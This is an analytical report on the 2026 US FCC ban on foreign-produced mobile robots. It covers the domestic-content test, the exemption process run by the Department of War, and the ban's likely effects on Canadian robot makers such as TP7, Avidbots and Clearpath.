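The FCC could still ban sales of the older models in the United States. In October 2025, in the order that restricted permissive changes, it created a procedure for banning further imports and marketing of equipment it had already authorized. Before imposing a ban, it must publish a proposal, allow at least 30 days for comments, and give particular weight to the finding that put the equipment on the list. People who already own the equipment can keep using it.

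The first use came on June 26, 2026, in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026). The drone news site DroneXL (2026) reported that the decision stopped imports and marketing of older equipment from the five Chinese companies that the FCC had listed in March 2021. The ban took effect on July 16, less than four months after the proposal on March 27. Dealers objected that they would lose money, and one said all its revenue came from Hikvision products. The FCC replied that such losses did not override national security.

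This precedent is less threatening to Canadian companies than it looks. The FCC based its decision partly on the finding that adversary countries could control or influence the manufacturers, and partly on the availability of other suppliers. The decision also did not cover anything the FCC had added to the list in 2025 or 2026, including foreign drones and routers.

The next proposals concerned drones. On July 17 the FCC proposed to stop imports of authorized drones from a list of named companies. Four days later the FCC (2026) proposed to do the same for "military-grade" drones from any foreign country. A drone would count as military-grade if it met any one of seven descriptions, and some of these cover ordinary commercial equipment:

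- It weighs 55 pounds or more at takeoff.
- It can spray pesticides or similar substances.
- It has a thermal camera.
- It has lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser.
- It is a docking station for drones.
- Its maker specially designed it to incorporate a defense article.
- It can fly in a coordinated swarm, including for a light show.

The proposal has exceptions for domestic drones, exempted models, federal use and commercial testing. It would not ground drones that people already own.

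TechRadar's *The FCC's drone ban brands ordinary consumer tech as 'military-grade'* reported that 98.6 percent of respondents opposed the plan and that even Skydio, DJI's main American rival, would not fully endorse it. People who write to a regulator are not a representative sample of the public, but such a lopsided response suggests that the plan would hurt many ordinary users. On August 28, the FCC refused three requests for more time to comment (*Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Foreign-Produced Military-Grade UAS*, 2026). The measure still seemed to be unfinished on December 1, when Timm (2026) described it as a proposal in *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban*, an article in the gun magazine Recoil.

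Canadian robot makers have reason to watch this decision. The June ban covered particular Chinese companies, but the military-grade proposal, like the robot ban, depends on where a product was built. If the FCC adopts the proposal, it will have shown that it is willing to withdraw market access from authorized products made in allied countries. Pillsbury already sees the proposal as a sign that the FCC will revisit old authorizations when security concerns change. The list of features is also a concern, since many warehouse carriers use lidar and charge at a dock.

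The FCC has not proposed anything similar for robots. If it did, makers would get some warning, though the June case suggests it would be months rather than years. The courts could also take the power away. In December 2025, Hikvision asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order that created the power, and the case was still pending when the FCC used the power in June.

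## When a robot counts as foreign-made

A robot that meets every condition of the ban's definition can still enter the US market if it qualifies as a "domestic end product" under 48 CFR 25.101(a). Otherwise, it counts as "foreign-produced." The interagency group took this test from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's rulebook for buying goods.

That section implements the Buy American statute, which directs federal agencies to prefer American products. A government supplier that fails the test can often still compete, because the agency usually just adds a percentage to its price when comparing bids. A robot maker that fails, however, needs an exemption to sell its new model to private customers.

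### The two-part test

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *25.101 General* sets two conditions:

- The product must be manufactured in the United States.
- The cost of its American components must exceed 65 percent of the cost of all its components if it is delivered from 2024 through 2028, and 75 percent if it is delivered in 2029 or later.

A separate rule applies to products made mostly of iron or steel, but few robots full of motors and electronics would fall under it.

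The correct figure for 2029 is 75 percent, although K&L Gates gives it as 70 percent and attributes that number to the FCC's online FAQ. The robot determination relies on the regulation, and the FCC (2026) used 75 percent on August 20 when it wrote out the same test in its revised entry for power inverters.

Lawyers generally consider a product "manufactured in the United States" if its last "substantial transformation" happened there, according to *FCC Issues Exemptions, Clarifications for Sweeping Prohibition of Foreign-Made Drones*, which explains how the test applies to drones. The term comes from customs law and means work that turns parts into a product with a new name, character or use. Building a warehouse robot from a frame, motors, sensors and circuit boards would normally qualify, but attaching the wheels and battery to a nearly finished import might not.

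In federal purchasing, the threshold depends on when the supplier delivers each item. *FAR Buy American Act Final Rule Prepublication* gives the example of a five-year contract awarded in 2027, under which the supplier must meet 65 percent at first and 75 percent by 2030. How the threshold applies to robots is less clear, because the FCC authorizes a model once and the maker then sells it for years. A robot with 68 percent American parts could be authorized in 2028 and, with no change to its design or parts, become foreign-produced on January 1, 2029. The authorization would probably stand, but the maker might no longer be free to modify the robot. A company designing a robot now would be wise to aim for 75 percent.

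### What counts as component cost

The percentage is a share of the cost of the parts, not of the robot's price, so assembly costs and the maker's profit do not count. A company that pays Michigan workers $20,000 to assemble each robot gets credit for manufacturing in the United States, but those wages do not raise its share of American components.

The cost of a component includes transport to the assembly plant and US customs duty, according to the defense purchasing rules on CustomsMobile. The general rules also include both. A tariff on imported parts therefore raises the foreign share of a robot's component cost. The maker also needs to know where its parts come from, since the defense rules treat components of unknown origin as foreign and the FCC is likely to do the same.

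Purchasing rules classify the parts that go directly into a product by where those parts were made, regardless of what they contain. The whole price of a battery pack made in Ohio from Chinese cells normally counts as American, while the whole price of a drive unit built in Ontario from American motors counts as foreign. This works against the many Canadian suppliers that buy American parts, build them into larger components and ship those back across the border.

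The FCC could take a stricter view of assemblies. Vacuum Wars' *What the FCC's New Robot Vacuum Rules Could Mean for Future Manufacturing* lists the treatment of complex electronic assemblies among the questions the agency had not publicly answered. Until the FCC answers it, a company is taking a risk if its robot passes only because of where its suppliers put the sub-assemblies together. The company has to certify to the FCC that its robot is not on the Covered List, and Sidley advises it to run the cost analysis now and document it.

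### Off-the-shelf robots

Federal purchasing rules waive the component-cost condition for "commercially available off-the-shelf" products, roughly those that the public buys in substantial quantities and the government buys unmodified. Such products only have to be manufactured in the United States. If the waiver applied to the robot ban, a company could assemble a robot vacuum in Texas entirely from Chinese parts and sell it as American.

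Advisers disagree about whether the waiver applies. Morrison Foerster says it does. Steptoe's *FCC Substantially Revises Covered List Restrictions on Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* says companies that planned to rely on the waiver should reconsider, and quotes the FCC's guidance that "all components, including COTS [commercially available off-the-shelf] components, must be considered." Steptoe was writing about inverters, but the FCC's list of questions and answers also covers robots.

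Steptoe is probably right that the waiver doesn't apply here. It was meant to spare government suppliers from tracing every part, and applying it to this rule would defeat the rule's purpose of building a domestic supply chain. A new model would also have trouble qualifying as a product that already sells in substantial quantities. Morrison Foerster's reading does have some support. The FCC's sentence is about off-the-shelf parts, whereas the waiver is for off-the-shelf finished products. The agency also rewrote only the inverter definition in August, and the robot definition still just refers to the regulation, which mentions the waiver. Even so, a maker should assume that it has to count its parts.

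### The same robot in Michigan and Ontario

Suppose a company assembles a warehouse robot in Michigan from $50,000 of components, of which $30,000 are American, $10,000 Canadian and $10,000 Chinese. The American share is 60 percent, so the robot counts as foreign-produced even though it was built in the United States.

To pass now, the company needs more than $32,500 of American components. If American replacements cost the same as the foreign parts, it has to replace just over $2,500 of foreign parts. For robots delivered from 2029, it needs more than $37,500 of American components, so it has to replace just over $7,500 of foreign parts. Replacing Canadian parts counts the same as replacing Chinese ones.

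| Version of the robot | American parts | American share | Through 2028 | From 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, original design | $30,000 | 60% | Fails | Fails |
| Michigan, $3,000 of foreign parts replaced | $33,000 | 66% | Passes | Fails |
| Michigan, $8,000 of foreign parts replaced | $38,000 | 76% | Passes | Passes |
| Ontario, original design | $30,000 | 60% | Fails | Fails |
| Ontario, all foreign parts replaced | $50,000 | 100% | Fails | Fails |

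American replacements will often cost more than the foreign parts. Because the test measures cost, a more expensive American part raises the American share further, so the company can pass by replacing fewer foreign parts. If American parts cost twice as much as foreign ones, the company would need to replace about $1,900 of foreign parts to pass now and a little over $6,000 to pass in 2029. Its total component cost would rise by the same amounts.

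Vacuum Wars lists housings, metal parts and battery-pack assembly among the easiest parts of a robot vacuum to replace, and motors, magnets, circuit boards, cameras and laser scanners among the hardest. Asia makes roughly 90 percent of the world's printed circuit boards, and American laser scanners of the right size for a vacuum are not yet made in large numbers. American suppliers can make many of the difficult parts, but often at industrial or military prices. A manufacturer can absorb such prices more easily in a $50,000 warehouse robot than in a household vacuum, so the first robots to pass the test are likely to be expensive.

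In this example, changing the battery supplier might be enough to raise the robot's American share above 65 percent. If the company buys a $3,000 pack from China, it could switch to an Ohio supplier that makes one for the same price from Chinese cells. Under the usual purchasing rules, the American share would rise to 66 percent, and the robot would pass even though the cells are Chinese.

A robot built in Ontario counts as foreign-made even if all its parts are American, because the rule's first condition is that a robot be manufactured in the United States. The rule treats it the same as a robot built in Shenzhen from Chinese parts. To pass the test, a Canadian company has to move its manufacturing to the United States.

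### Canadian parts under three sets of rules

The US military's purchasing rules are more favorable to Canada. They use the same two-part test and percentages, but DFARS's *225.101 General*, part of the Pentagon's supplement to the general rulebook, counts "U.S. and qualifying country components" together. Qualifying countries, which include Canada but not China, are allies and partners that have reciprocal defense purchasing arrangements with the United States.

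Under the military rules, the Michigan robot's $10,000 of Canadian parts would be counted together with its $30,000 of American parts. The total of $40,000 is 80 percent of the component cost, enough for the robot to count as domestic both now and in 2029. The Ontario robot would not count as domestic, but it could count as a "qualifying country" product, which military buyers generally treat as equal to an American one.

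Canadian parts count as foreign under the ban because the determination uses the general rule rather than the military one. The choice is odd, since the Department of War already treats Canadian suppliers as partners when it buys equipment for its forces. The military rule would have kept the same limits on Chinese content while letting Canadian parts count toward the threshold. But Canadian factories would have gained little, because that rule also requires a domestic product to be manufactured in the United States.

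Canadian and Chinese parts currently count toward the same limit on foreign parts in an American robot. In a $50,000 set of components, foreign parts must cost less than $17,500 through 2028 and less than $12,500 from 2029. If a maker cannot find a substitute for $10,000 of Chinese parts, it has less than $7,500 left for Canadian parts through 2028 and less than $2,500 from 2029.

CUSMA, the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico, does not exempt robots from the ban either. Its rules of origin determine only whether a product qualifies for lower or zero tariffs. Depending on the product, the maker may have to show that work in the region moved imported materials into a new tariff category, or that enough of the product's value comes from the three countries. The Ontario robot, with 80 percent of its parts by cost from Canada and the United States, would probably qualify,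 but it would still be illegal to import without FCC authorization.

| Rules | What they decide | Michigan robot, original design | Ontario robot, original design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot ban | Whether a new model needs an exemption | Foreign, at 60% | Foreign, whatever its parts |
| Military purchasing | How military buyers treat its origin | Domestic, at 80% | Not domestic, but generally treated as equal |
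| CUSMA origin | Whether it gets preferential tariffs | Matters only if exported to Canada or Mexico | Probably qualifies |

The robot determination borrowed the Buy American definition of a domestic product without the exceptions that normally go with it. For many larger federal purchases, the government waives the Buy American statute for products from countries, including Canada, that have opened their own public purchasing to American firms under a World Trade Organization agreement. That waiver is in a different part of the purchasing rules from the definition.

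### Ownership and design

The test does not depend on who owns the company, so a Canadian company can pass it and an American one can fail. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* points out that building in an allied country such as Britain or Japan does not help an American company.

If a company from Kitchener, Ontario, owned the Michigan plant and raised the robot's American share to 66 percent, it would not need the Department of War's permission to sell the robot. Its position would also be fairly secure because, according to Sidley, a robot that passes this test is not on the Covered List and so has no exemption to lose. Drones that pass the same test are exempt only until January 1, 2028. The robot would still need an ordinary FCC authorization. Element's *FCC Covered List*, a guide from a testing laboratory, warns that a single radio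 module or microprocessor covered by the FCC's July order on components makes the whole product ineligible, however little the part costs.

The company could keep its engineers in Kitchener, which the stricter definition for routers would not have allowed. Where a maker designed a robot and its software matters only if the robot fails the test and the maker applies for an exemption, because the application includes a question about this.

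The ban makes no exception for American companies that rely on foreign factories or parts. Contract manufacturers in China have built the Roomba, the best-known American robot vacuum, since the first model went on sale in 2002, according to Vacuum Wars. A new Roomba built there would be foreign-produced. Semafor reported that many American robot makers still use Chinese components or do some assembly overseas, which could make their new robots ineligible too. Andrew Kang, who runs the robot-investment company RoboStrategy, told Semafor that the limits the rule creates are "almost impossible to solve for in the short term."

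Evan Beard was happier with the ban. His American company, Standard Bots, designs almost all its own parts and has a heavily American supply chain. He told Semafor he stayed up late on the night of the ban taking calls from prospective customers. But Standard Bots makes industrial robot arms, which the ban does not cover when they are fixed in place, so its success does not show that makers of mobile robots can find enough American parts.

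## How a maker can apply for an exemption

A company can still sell a new Ontario-built robot in the United States if the Department of War grants the robot a Conditional Approval. The company can then apply for an ordinary equipment authorization, according to the FCC's fact sheet.

### What goes into the application

The maker emails its application to the FCC as a machine-readable PDF. Morgan Lewis gives the fullest account of what it must contain.

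The company first gives its legal name, place of incorporation and principal place of business, and lists all its parents, subsidiaries, affiliates and joint ventures. It names every beneficial owner of at least 5 percent of its equity, and gives the nationality and country of residence of its directors and senior executives. It must also disclose any ownership, control, influence, financing or material support from a foreign government. The Canadian government counts as a foreign government, so a Canadian start-up would probably have to list its federal research grants, though nothing suggests that such grants count against an applicant.

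The company then submits a detailed bill of materials for the robot. It has to declare every component, even a cheap Chinese radio module, and give the country of origin of each one, of the design, and of the onboard software and firmware. It identifies who owns the intellectual property, who issues software updates, and where the robot is manufactured, assembled and tested. It also has to show how much its supply chain depends on each country, by value and by production volume, and name any supplier it could not replace, with a backup plan.

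The company must then explain why it does not already make the robot in the United States, why it chose foreign sources and whether alternatives exist. For many Canadian companies, the reason is that they started in Canada and their engineers live there. No one outside the Department knows whether it considers that a good reason.

The last part of the application is a detailed, dated plan to establish or expand US manufacturing of the robot. The company describes what it already makes or assembles in the United States, its facilities and headcount, and the percentage of components it assembles there. It then sets out its investments and financing over the next one to five years, with milestones. Sidley found this part more demanding than the router application because a robot maker must give figures for its planned hiring, investment and additional floor space.

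A Canadian maker of warehouse carriers might promise, for example, to lease 15,000 square feet in Ohio by the end of 2027, spend $2 million on equipment, hire 12 people, and assemble all its US-bound robots there by 2029. The government has not published a minimum, so it is unclear whether that would be enough.

### Promises, reports and penalties

A corporate officer must certify that the application is complete and accurate, and that the company will promptly disclose any material change. After approval, a designated person or office reports to the Department every quarter on the manufacturing plan. Sidley points out that the plan the company filed becomes the benchmark for those reports, so an optimistic hiring target can cause trouble later.

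A company that knowingly violates the terms of its approval, or materially misrepresents something to the government, loses the approval and can never apply again. Morrison Foerster notes that this is in addition to any other legal penalties.

It is less clear what happens to a company that falls behind, such as a start-up that promises a factory by 2028 and then fails to raise the money. That is not obviously a "knowing" violation, especially if the company reported the problem promptly. The drone rules are stricter as written. The FCC wrote in August that a drone approval will end if the applicant fails to adhere to its plan, and it did not limit this to deliberate failures. A robot maker would be safer promising only what it can already finance.

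Applications are due by January 1, 2028. According to Sidley, a company that misses the deadline can no longer apply for an individual exemption. An Ontario robot designed in 2029 could then enter the American commercial market only if an earlier approval covered it.

A maker therefore has reason to ask for approval of more than one model. The Department can approve a class of devices, and Morgan Lewis says a class could cover the devices of a specified company. Router makers have obtained class approvals. The Department cleared one Calix router in May, four more models in June, and two whole product classes in July. Sagemcom went from five named routers to a whole class in seven weeks. In both cases, the July approval kept the end date of the one before it.

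The government might extend the deadline. Drone approvals were due to end on December 31, 2026, but in July the Department decided to let them continue. A company that waits for an extension still risks losing access to the American market.

### Who decides

The FCC receives the applications but does not decide them. Under its July 28 notice, only the Department of War can exempt a robot, while either that department or the Department of Homeland Security can exempt a power inverter. The FCC says it must update the list when the Department of War exempts a robot. It announced the Husqvarna approvals on the day they took effect.

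The Department has broad discretion. It can ask for more information and can deny an incomplete application. It has not committed to a timetable, and the ban continues to apply while a company waits. Its decisions are final unless the Department itself adjusts them.

The guidance offers no appeal. A rejected company could still challenge the decision in federal court, since an agency cannot prevent court review by calling its decisions final. But judges are usually reluctant to second-guess national security findings, and a small company could run out of money before it got a ruling. The guidance bars repeat applications only from companies that broke their terms or misled the government, so other companies could apply again. A better-prepared second application would probably be more useful than a court challenge, provided the company had time to file it before the deadline.

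### How the other procedures differ

| Product | Who can approve | List of pre-cleared models | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | War or Homeland Security | Yes, the Blue UAS list, until January 1, 2028 | Indefinitely, if the maker keeps to its plan and passes updated vetting |
| Consumer routers | War or Homeland Security | No | About 18 months |
| Power inverters | War or Homeland Security | No | No approvals by September 9, 2026 |
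| Advanced robotic devices | War only | No | No term in the guidance |

A maker does not need a Conditional Approval for a drone on the Blue UAS list, a Pentagon list of drones and drone components that have already passed its checks. Sidley notes that ground robots have no equivalent. This is the most important difference for robot makers. Even if the US Army had bought and tested a Canadian inspection robot, its maker would have to file a full application before selling the same new model to a power company.

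The Department can also clear products without waiting for each maker to apply. In June it exempted foreign-made toy drones as a class. The robot determination allows it to clear "a class of such devices", which seems broad enough to include robots built in Canada by companies free of Chinese control. Canada's government could ask for such an exemption, which would spare small companies from having to apply, but the Department has shown no sign of considering one.

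### The approvals so far

The FCC announced the first robot approvals on September 9, 2026. They cover four robotic lawn mower platforms from the Swedish company Husqvarna: the 305v IQ, 310v IQ, 420v IQ and 440v IQ. Husqvarna Group (2026) announced two days later that it was the first robotics company to receive an approval.

*FCC Grants First Robotics Ban Exemption to a Robomower Company* (Davis, 2026) reported that Husqvarna can sell products based on the four platforms indefinitely and expects to launch them in the United States in 2027. The FCC left the end date for Husqvarna's approval blank, although it gave router approvals in the same notice an end date of March 6, 2028. The FCC explained that open-ended approvals for drones depend on the manufacturing plan. Husqvarna's approval probably does too, but the explanation refers only to drones.

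Stores never had to stop selling Husqvarna robot mowers that were already authorized. Some coverage has exaggerated what changed, including *Your Husqvarna Robot Lawn Mower May Have Been Illegal In The US* (Greenbaum, 2026), which described the company's mowers as banned until recently.

No other robot maker appears to have received a Conditional Approval by early December. Intel's waiver in October was a different kind of decision, made by the FCC itself. No Canadian robot company is known to have received approval, and none appears to have announced an application. But the FCC's notices name only successful applicants, so a Canadian company could have a pending or refused application without the public knowing.

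The notices also omit application dates, which makes it hard to say how long a decision takes. Husqvarna cannot have waited more than 43 days, because the process opened on July 28. For later applicants there is no such limit. The dates do allow a comparison between products:

| Product | Days from listing to first approval | Companies approved within 130 days of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 85 | 5 |
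| Consumer routers | 22 | 17 |
| Advanced robotic devices | 43 | 1, as far as is known |

For robots, the 130 days ended on December 5, 2026. The Department quickly approved its first robots and then seems to have stopped, while router approvals continued into late November. It may be reviewing robots more strictly, or it may have fewer applications for them. Router makers replace their models often and had an urgent reason to apply. Many robot makers still have authorized models to sell and more than a year until the deadline.

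The drone and router approvals are more encouraging, because they suggest that the Department is unlikely to reject a Canadian company for being foreign. Eighteen drone companies and 21 router companies had approvals by September 9, including Nokia of Finland, ABZ Innovation of Hungary and several Taiwanese manufacturers. Verity, a Swiss company, won approval for an indoor drone that takes inventory by itself, much like a warehouse robot.

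### Can a company win approval without moving production?

Smith asked the FCC whether a company could get approval without moving its operations to the United States. The agency did not respond.

A company does not have to move manufacturing to the United States before getting an approval, since only foreign-produced robots need one. Husqvarna's main factory for robotic mowers is in the Czech Republic, according to ABB, an engineering company that modernized the factory's electrical systems. Morgan Lewis describes the approval as a transition measure that lets a maker keep getting authorizations while it works to bring manufacturing to the United States.

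A company almost certainly has to promise some American manufacturing. Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* says that an applicant must commit to a plan to move production of the device to the United States. The Department could in theory accept a minimal plan, or waive the requirement for a trusted company, but there is no known case of either.

Husqvarna had to submit a manufacturing plan like every other applicant, though its public statement could give a different impression. Its chief executive, Glen Instone, said the approval reflected the company's standards for "quality, security, and how we manage customer data" under European privacy rules. He did not mention an American factory in the remarks that Davis quotes. Instone was also promoting the company's lawn mowers, and security is a better selling point than a promise to the Department of War. Neither the company nor the government appears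 to have published the plan.

The same is true of the drones and routers. The FCC's notices list products and dates but not factories, investments or jobs, so an outsider cannot tell whether Verity promised an assembly line or a few workers to fit batteries. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) also lists the US manufacturing requirements as an important unknown.

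The main uncertainty is how much production a company must move to the United States. The requirement is to "establish or expand" US manufacturing of the robot. Read literally, this does not require a company to close its Canadian factory or to reach 65 percent American components by any particular date. A company could plausibly propose to assemble robots for American customers in Michigan and keep building in Ontario for everyone else. Proposing only a sales office or a repair shop would be risky, because neither manufactures anything.

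The first router approvals that the Department granted, to Netgear and Adtran, expire on October 1, 2027. Its decision on whether to renew them should give robot makers better evidence of what to expect. If the Department renews them after modest progress, robot makers can expect some patience. If it refuses, they will have three months to strengthen their own plans before the application deadline.

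Intel's waiver shows that a company can sometimes get a waiver without promising new production. Reuters reported that the FCC granted it to prevent disruptions to the chip manufacturing services that Intel's customers rely on. A Canadian company could make a similar argument if an American factory depended on one of its older robots that needed a hardware change. But this kind of waiver would not help with a new model.

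### What it costs a small company

The application requires a company to disclose some of its most sensitive information, including its suppliers, ownership and investment plans for several years. Sidley advises companies to weigh the risk of disclosing this against the value of the American market. Fenwick tells applicants to expect follow-up questions from officials, which means more work for lawyers and engineers. No one has published a typical legal bill, but it will be a greater burden for a start-up with no compliance staff than it was for Husqvarna.

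Disclosure could be awkward for TP7, which told Smith that it gets much of its hardware overseas, including from China, and that changing suppliers would be costly. It would have to describe that dependence in detail to the agency that decides whether its robot is a security risk. But its lab in Boston might make a promise to build robots in the United States more believable.

The factory is likely to be the largest cost. Suppose a start-up in Kitchener could sell $2 million of robots a year in the United States and keep $800,000 after the cost of building them. To win approval, it promises to open a small assembly shop in Michigan. The shop costs $1.5 million to set up and $600,000 a year more to run than doing the same work in Ontario. That leaves $200,000 a year, so the company needs seven and a half years to earn back its investment. Few investors would wait that long, because the robot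 may be out of date in four years.

A company with $10 million of American sales and the same margin could earn back its investment in about 13 months, even if its shop cost twice as much to set up and run. The requirement is therefore much harder on small companies, although the Department applies the same rules to everyone. A small company could reduce the cost by paying an American contract manufacturer to assemble its robots. It is unclear whether the Department would accept this as the applicant's own US manufacturing, so it seems worth asking before signing a lease.

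The government has a reasonable case for reviewing companies individually. An individual application would show, for example, whether a plant in Ontario is Chinese-owned, who wrote the software and who could send updates to the robots. Because the company must report material changes, the Department should also learn if a Chinese investor later buys a large stake.

All of these benefits come from the questions about ownership, parts and software. The manufacturing plan adds nothing to them. Its separate aim is to reduce dependence on foreign factories, and it is the reason approval is so expensive for a small company.

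The application requires surprisingly little information about security itself. Morgan Lewis's list of required information includes the origin of the software but no independent code audit or hacking test. Taft's *Robotics and Power Equipment Manufacturers Face Expanded FCC National Security Review Requirements* advises companies to gather cybersecurity information anyway, because it would probably support their case. A Canadian company should follow that advice, since evidence of good security costs far less than a factory, though under the current guidance that evidence probably cannot replace the factory plan. The Department could let companies from allied countries pass a demanding security review instead. That would address the hacking risk more directly and give small companies a realistic way to apply.

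## What Canadian companies stand to lose and how they can respond

When Smith interviewed them in August, two Canadian industry leaders expected the ban to slow companies' growth. Jayson Myers runs Next Generation Manufacturing Canada (NGen), an industry-led group that promotes advanced manufacturing. He called the ban "really worrying" because the country's most innovative companies see the United States as their major market and base their growth plans on it. Ryan Gariepy chairs the Canadian Robotics Council, a Toronto non-profit, and co-founded the robot maker Clearpath Robotics. He said the ban would make it harder for a company in Canada to grow "unless there is a higher adoption of robotics in Canada."

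In Smith's report, neither man estimated the losses. Canada's poor statistics on its robotics industry would make any estimate difficult.

### How large the industry is

The usual estimate is that Canada has about 300 robotics companies. *Robotics Technologies Adoption*, a Statistics Canada study by Chatti, Di Marco and Li (2024), puts the number at nearly 300 and describes most of them as small and at an early stage. The online automation marketplace HowToRobot.com found 249 suppliers in a study with the trade association A3, according to Robotics 24/7's *Canada robotics sector stays close to manufacturing, finds HowToRobot.com and A3 study*. The investment agency Invest Ontario claims more than 350 in that province alone, according to WEDC's *Automation gains ground in Canadian factories*.

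These counts differ because they include different kinds of companies. Ontario's examples include the foreign multinationals Siemens, Autodesk and Rockwell Automation, which have offices in the province. The count of 249 includes consultants and distributors.

The breakdown of those 249 suppliers is more useful than the total:

| Type of supplier | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Integrators, which install and connect other companies' machines | 142 | 57% |
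| Makers of components | 49 | 20% |
| Makers of robots | 33 | 13% |
| Advisers | 16 | 6% |
| Distributors | 9 | 4% |

The ban covers finished mobile robots. Even if all 33 robot makers built mobile ones, it would directly affect only about one supplier in eight, and some of the 33 certainly build fixed arms. An integrator could also fall under the ban if it mounts an arm on a self-driving base in Canada and sells the result as a new robot. The study cites revenue figures from 2021, so it probably missed recent start-ups, which are the companies most exposed. Still, the ban probably affects only dozens of Canadian companies directly. Statistics Canada similarly said in 2020 that the country had no significant number of firms producing robot hardware.

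The data on exports are less informative. According to the University of Toronto Robotics Institute's *New report and ecosystem data from the Canadian Robotics Council*, 58 percent of Canadian robotics firms export and 42 percent started within the previous ten years. The federal government commissioned the data, which date from about early 2023. They count firms rather than sales, so a company that exports one robot a year counts as much as one that exports everything it makes. They also do not show what share of exports goes to the United States.

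There seem to be no good public figures for the industry's US sales or for how many people Canadian robot makers employ. The federal government has marked its profile of the industry, *Invest in Canada*, as archived and out of date. Vention, a Montreal supplier of factory automation, has revenue of more than $60 million, about three quarters of it from the United States, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robotics supplier to Hershey, 3M says Trump's new tariffs miss the mark* (2025). That fits what Myers says about growth plans, but one company is not enough evidence to generalize to all 300.

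### Who is exposed

TP7 AI Robotics is the clearest case of a mobile robot company with no authorized model, since its co-founder said in August that the FCC had not approved its robots. AXIBO, founded by three McMaster University engineering graduates, is probably in the same position. It raised $12 million to build "made in Canada" humanoids and hoped to unveil a first prototype in early 2026, according to The Forge's *Engineering graduates' robotics startup AXIBO raises $12M* (2025), so it is unlikely to have had a finished humanoid authorized by July. Being made in Canada may help AXIBO's robots sell at home, but it makes new ones ineligible in the United States.

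Mirsee Robotics, another maker of humanoids, may belong in this group. The Peak's *Canada needs to get serious about robots* lists it among the industry's big names, but Mirsee does not appear to have announced an FCC authorization for its humanoids.

Investors value a humanoid start-up mostly on the sales it might make in five or ten years. If selling in the largest market now requires an exemption or an American factory, the start-up is worth less today, even before it loses any sales.

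**Mobile robots with authorized models.** Avidbots, from Kitchener, Ontario, has sold its floor-cleaning robot, Neo, in the United States for years, so the FCC has almost certainly authorized it, and Avidbots can keep selling it. According to an anonymous blog post, *Canadian robotics automation manufacturers*, Avidbots deploys only 15 percent of its robots in Canada. This is weak evidence and doesn't show how many of the rest go to American customers, but it suggests that Avidbots could not easily survive on Canadian sales alone.

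Clearpath's wheeled research robots probably belong here too. Researchers tend to want current sensors and computers, so an old authorized model may lose its appeal sooner in a laboratory than in a supermarket.

**Companies with American production.** Milwaukee-based Rockwell Automation bought Clearpath and its warehouse-robot business, OTTO Motors, in 2023 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Rockwell has built OTTO's robots on one of its own production lines since October 2025, according to the same anonymous blog post. If that line is in the United States and enough of the parts are American, Rockwell can launch new OTTO models there without an exemption. Rockwell does not appear to have published what share of the parts is American.

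An American office is not enough. TP7 has a laboratory in Boston but does not build its robots there.

**Fixed robots, parts and software.** The ban does not cover most of what these companies sell:

- Mecademic designs, manufactures and assembles small industrial robot arms in Montreal, according to Plant Automation Technology's *Mecademic Robotics*.
- Robotiq, from Quebec City, makes grippers, sensors, software and workcells, which are complete stations built around a robot. In June it launched a platform to help factories install robots faster, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Robotiq launches AI platform to speed up robot deployment in factories* (2026).
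- Autonomique, based in Montreal and Menlo Park, California, supplies AI for factory robots, according to BetaKit's *Autonomique says backflipping robots are not the point*.
- Vention sells equipment and software for automating factories, most of which stays in one place.

Waabi, the autonomous trucking company that The Peak lists alongside Mirsee, is also outside the ban because the definition excludes vehicles for public roads. Cellula Robotics, a British Columbia maker of uncrewed underwater vehicles, is outside the ban too.

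Parts makers could still lose business indirectly. If an American company puts a Robotiq gripper on a mobile robot, the gripper counts toward the robot's foreign content, so the company has a reason to look for an American one. Software companies are in a better position because an American manufacturer can use Canadian code without failing the test for a domestic robot. If the ban leads to more robot factories in the United States, Autonomique could gain customers.

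| Group | Companies | Sales of current products in the US | Sales of new products in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots, no authorized model | TP7; probably AXIBO; possibly Mirsee | None without an exemption | None without an exemption or US production |
| Mobile robots, authorized models | Avidbots; probably Clearpath | Continue | Blocked without an exemption or US production |
| Mobile robots built in the US | Possibly OTTO Motors | Continue | Allowed if enough parts are American |
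| Fixed robots, parts and software | Mecademic, Robotiq, Vention, Autonomique | Continue | Continue, with some indirect losses for parts makers |

The warning that the ban threatens to shut Canadian companies out of their largest market is therefore accurate for the first group, at least for commercial sales. Avidbots could be shut out over several years if it does nothing. The warning is wrong for Mecademic and Robotiq, whose new products can still enter the US market.

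The warning matters even though the first group has few companies, because much of the industry's new investment is going into mobile robots and humanoids. A country that cannot grow companies in those fields may end up supplying parts to countries that can.

### Three companies in the news

TP7, incorporated in 2024, makes mobile robots that use AI to do several kinds of factory work. It grew out of research backed by the chipmaker Nvidia and by SFU VentureLabs, a start-up program in Vancouver. Hadley Fox, its co-founder and chief technology officer, told Smith he had expected the Trump administration to extend its protectionism to robotics eventually.

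TP7 expected the ban but had not found a way around it. Many of its Chinese suppliers used to make parts for electric cars and have moved into robotics, and Fox described them as fast and cheap. "We don't have the capability to match their price at the moment," he said. Even so, he was looking at other suppliers.

TP7 may be able to continue its pilots in American factories for a while under the FCC's import rules for testing, if it also has permission to operate the robots. But pilots are meant to lead to orders, and a factory manager has less reason to spend months training staff on a robot that TP7 may never be allowed to sell. TP7 could lose these customers before it decides how to respond.

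ZeroKey, a Calgary company, has sold its AI-powered robotics technology to large manufacturers, including carmakers. It is best known for positioning systems that track tools and machines inside a building. The ban probably does not cover these systems, because they are not robots that move across the floor. Matthew Lowe, ZeroKey's chief executive, told Smith that the ban would backfire on American manufacturers by denying them the best equipment, but he did not say that his company would lose its American market.

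The third company is probably Windo. A photograph in Global News's August 8 report has the file name "Sebastien-Methot". A Sébastien Méthot is the chief executive and co-founder of Nettoyage Windo, a Montreal company that cleans windows with drones, according to Startupfest's *Sébastien Méthot*. The photograph most likely shows him, though the file name alone does not prove it.

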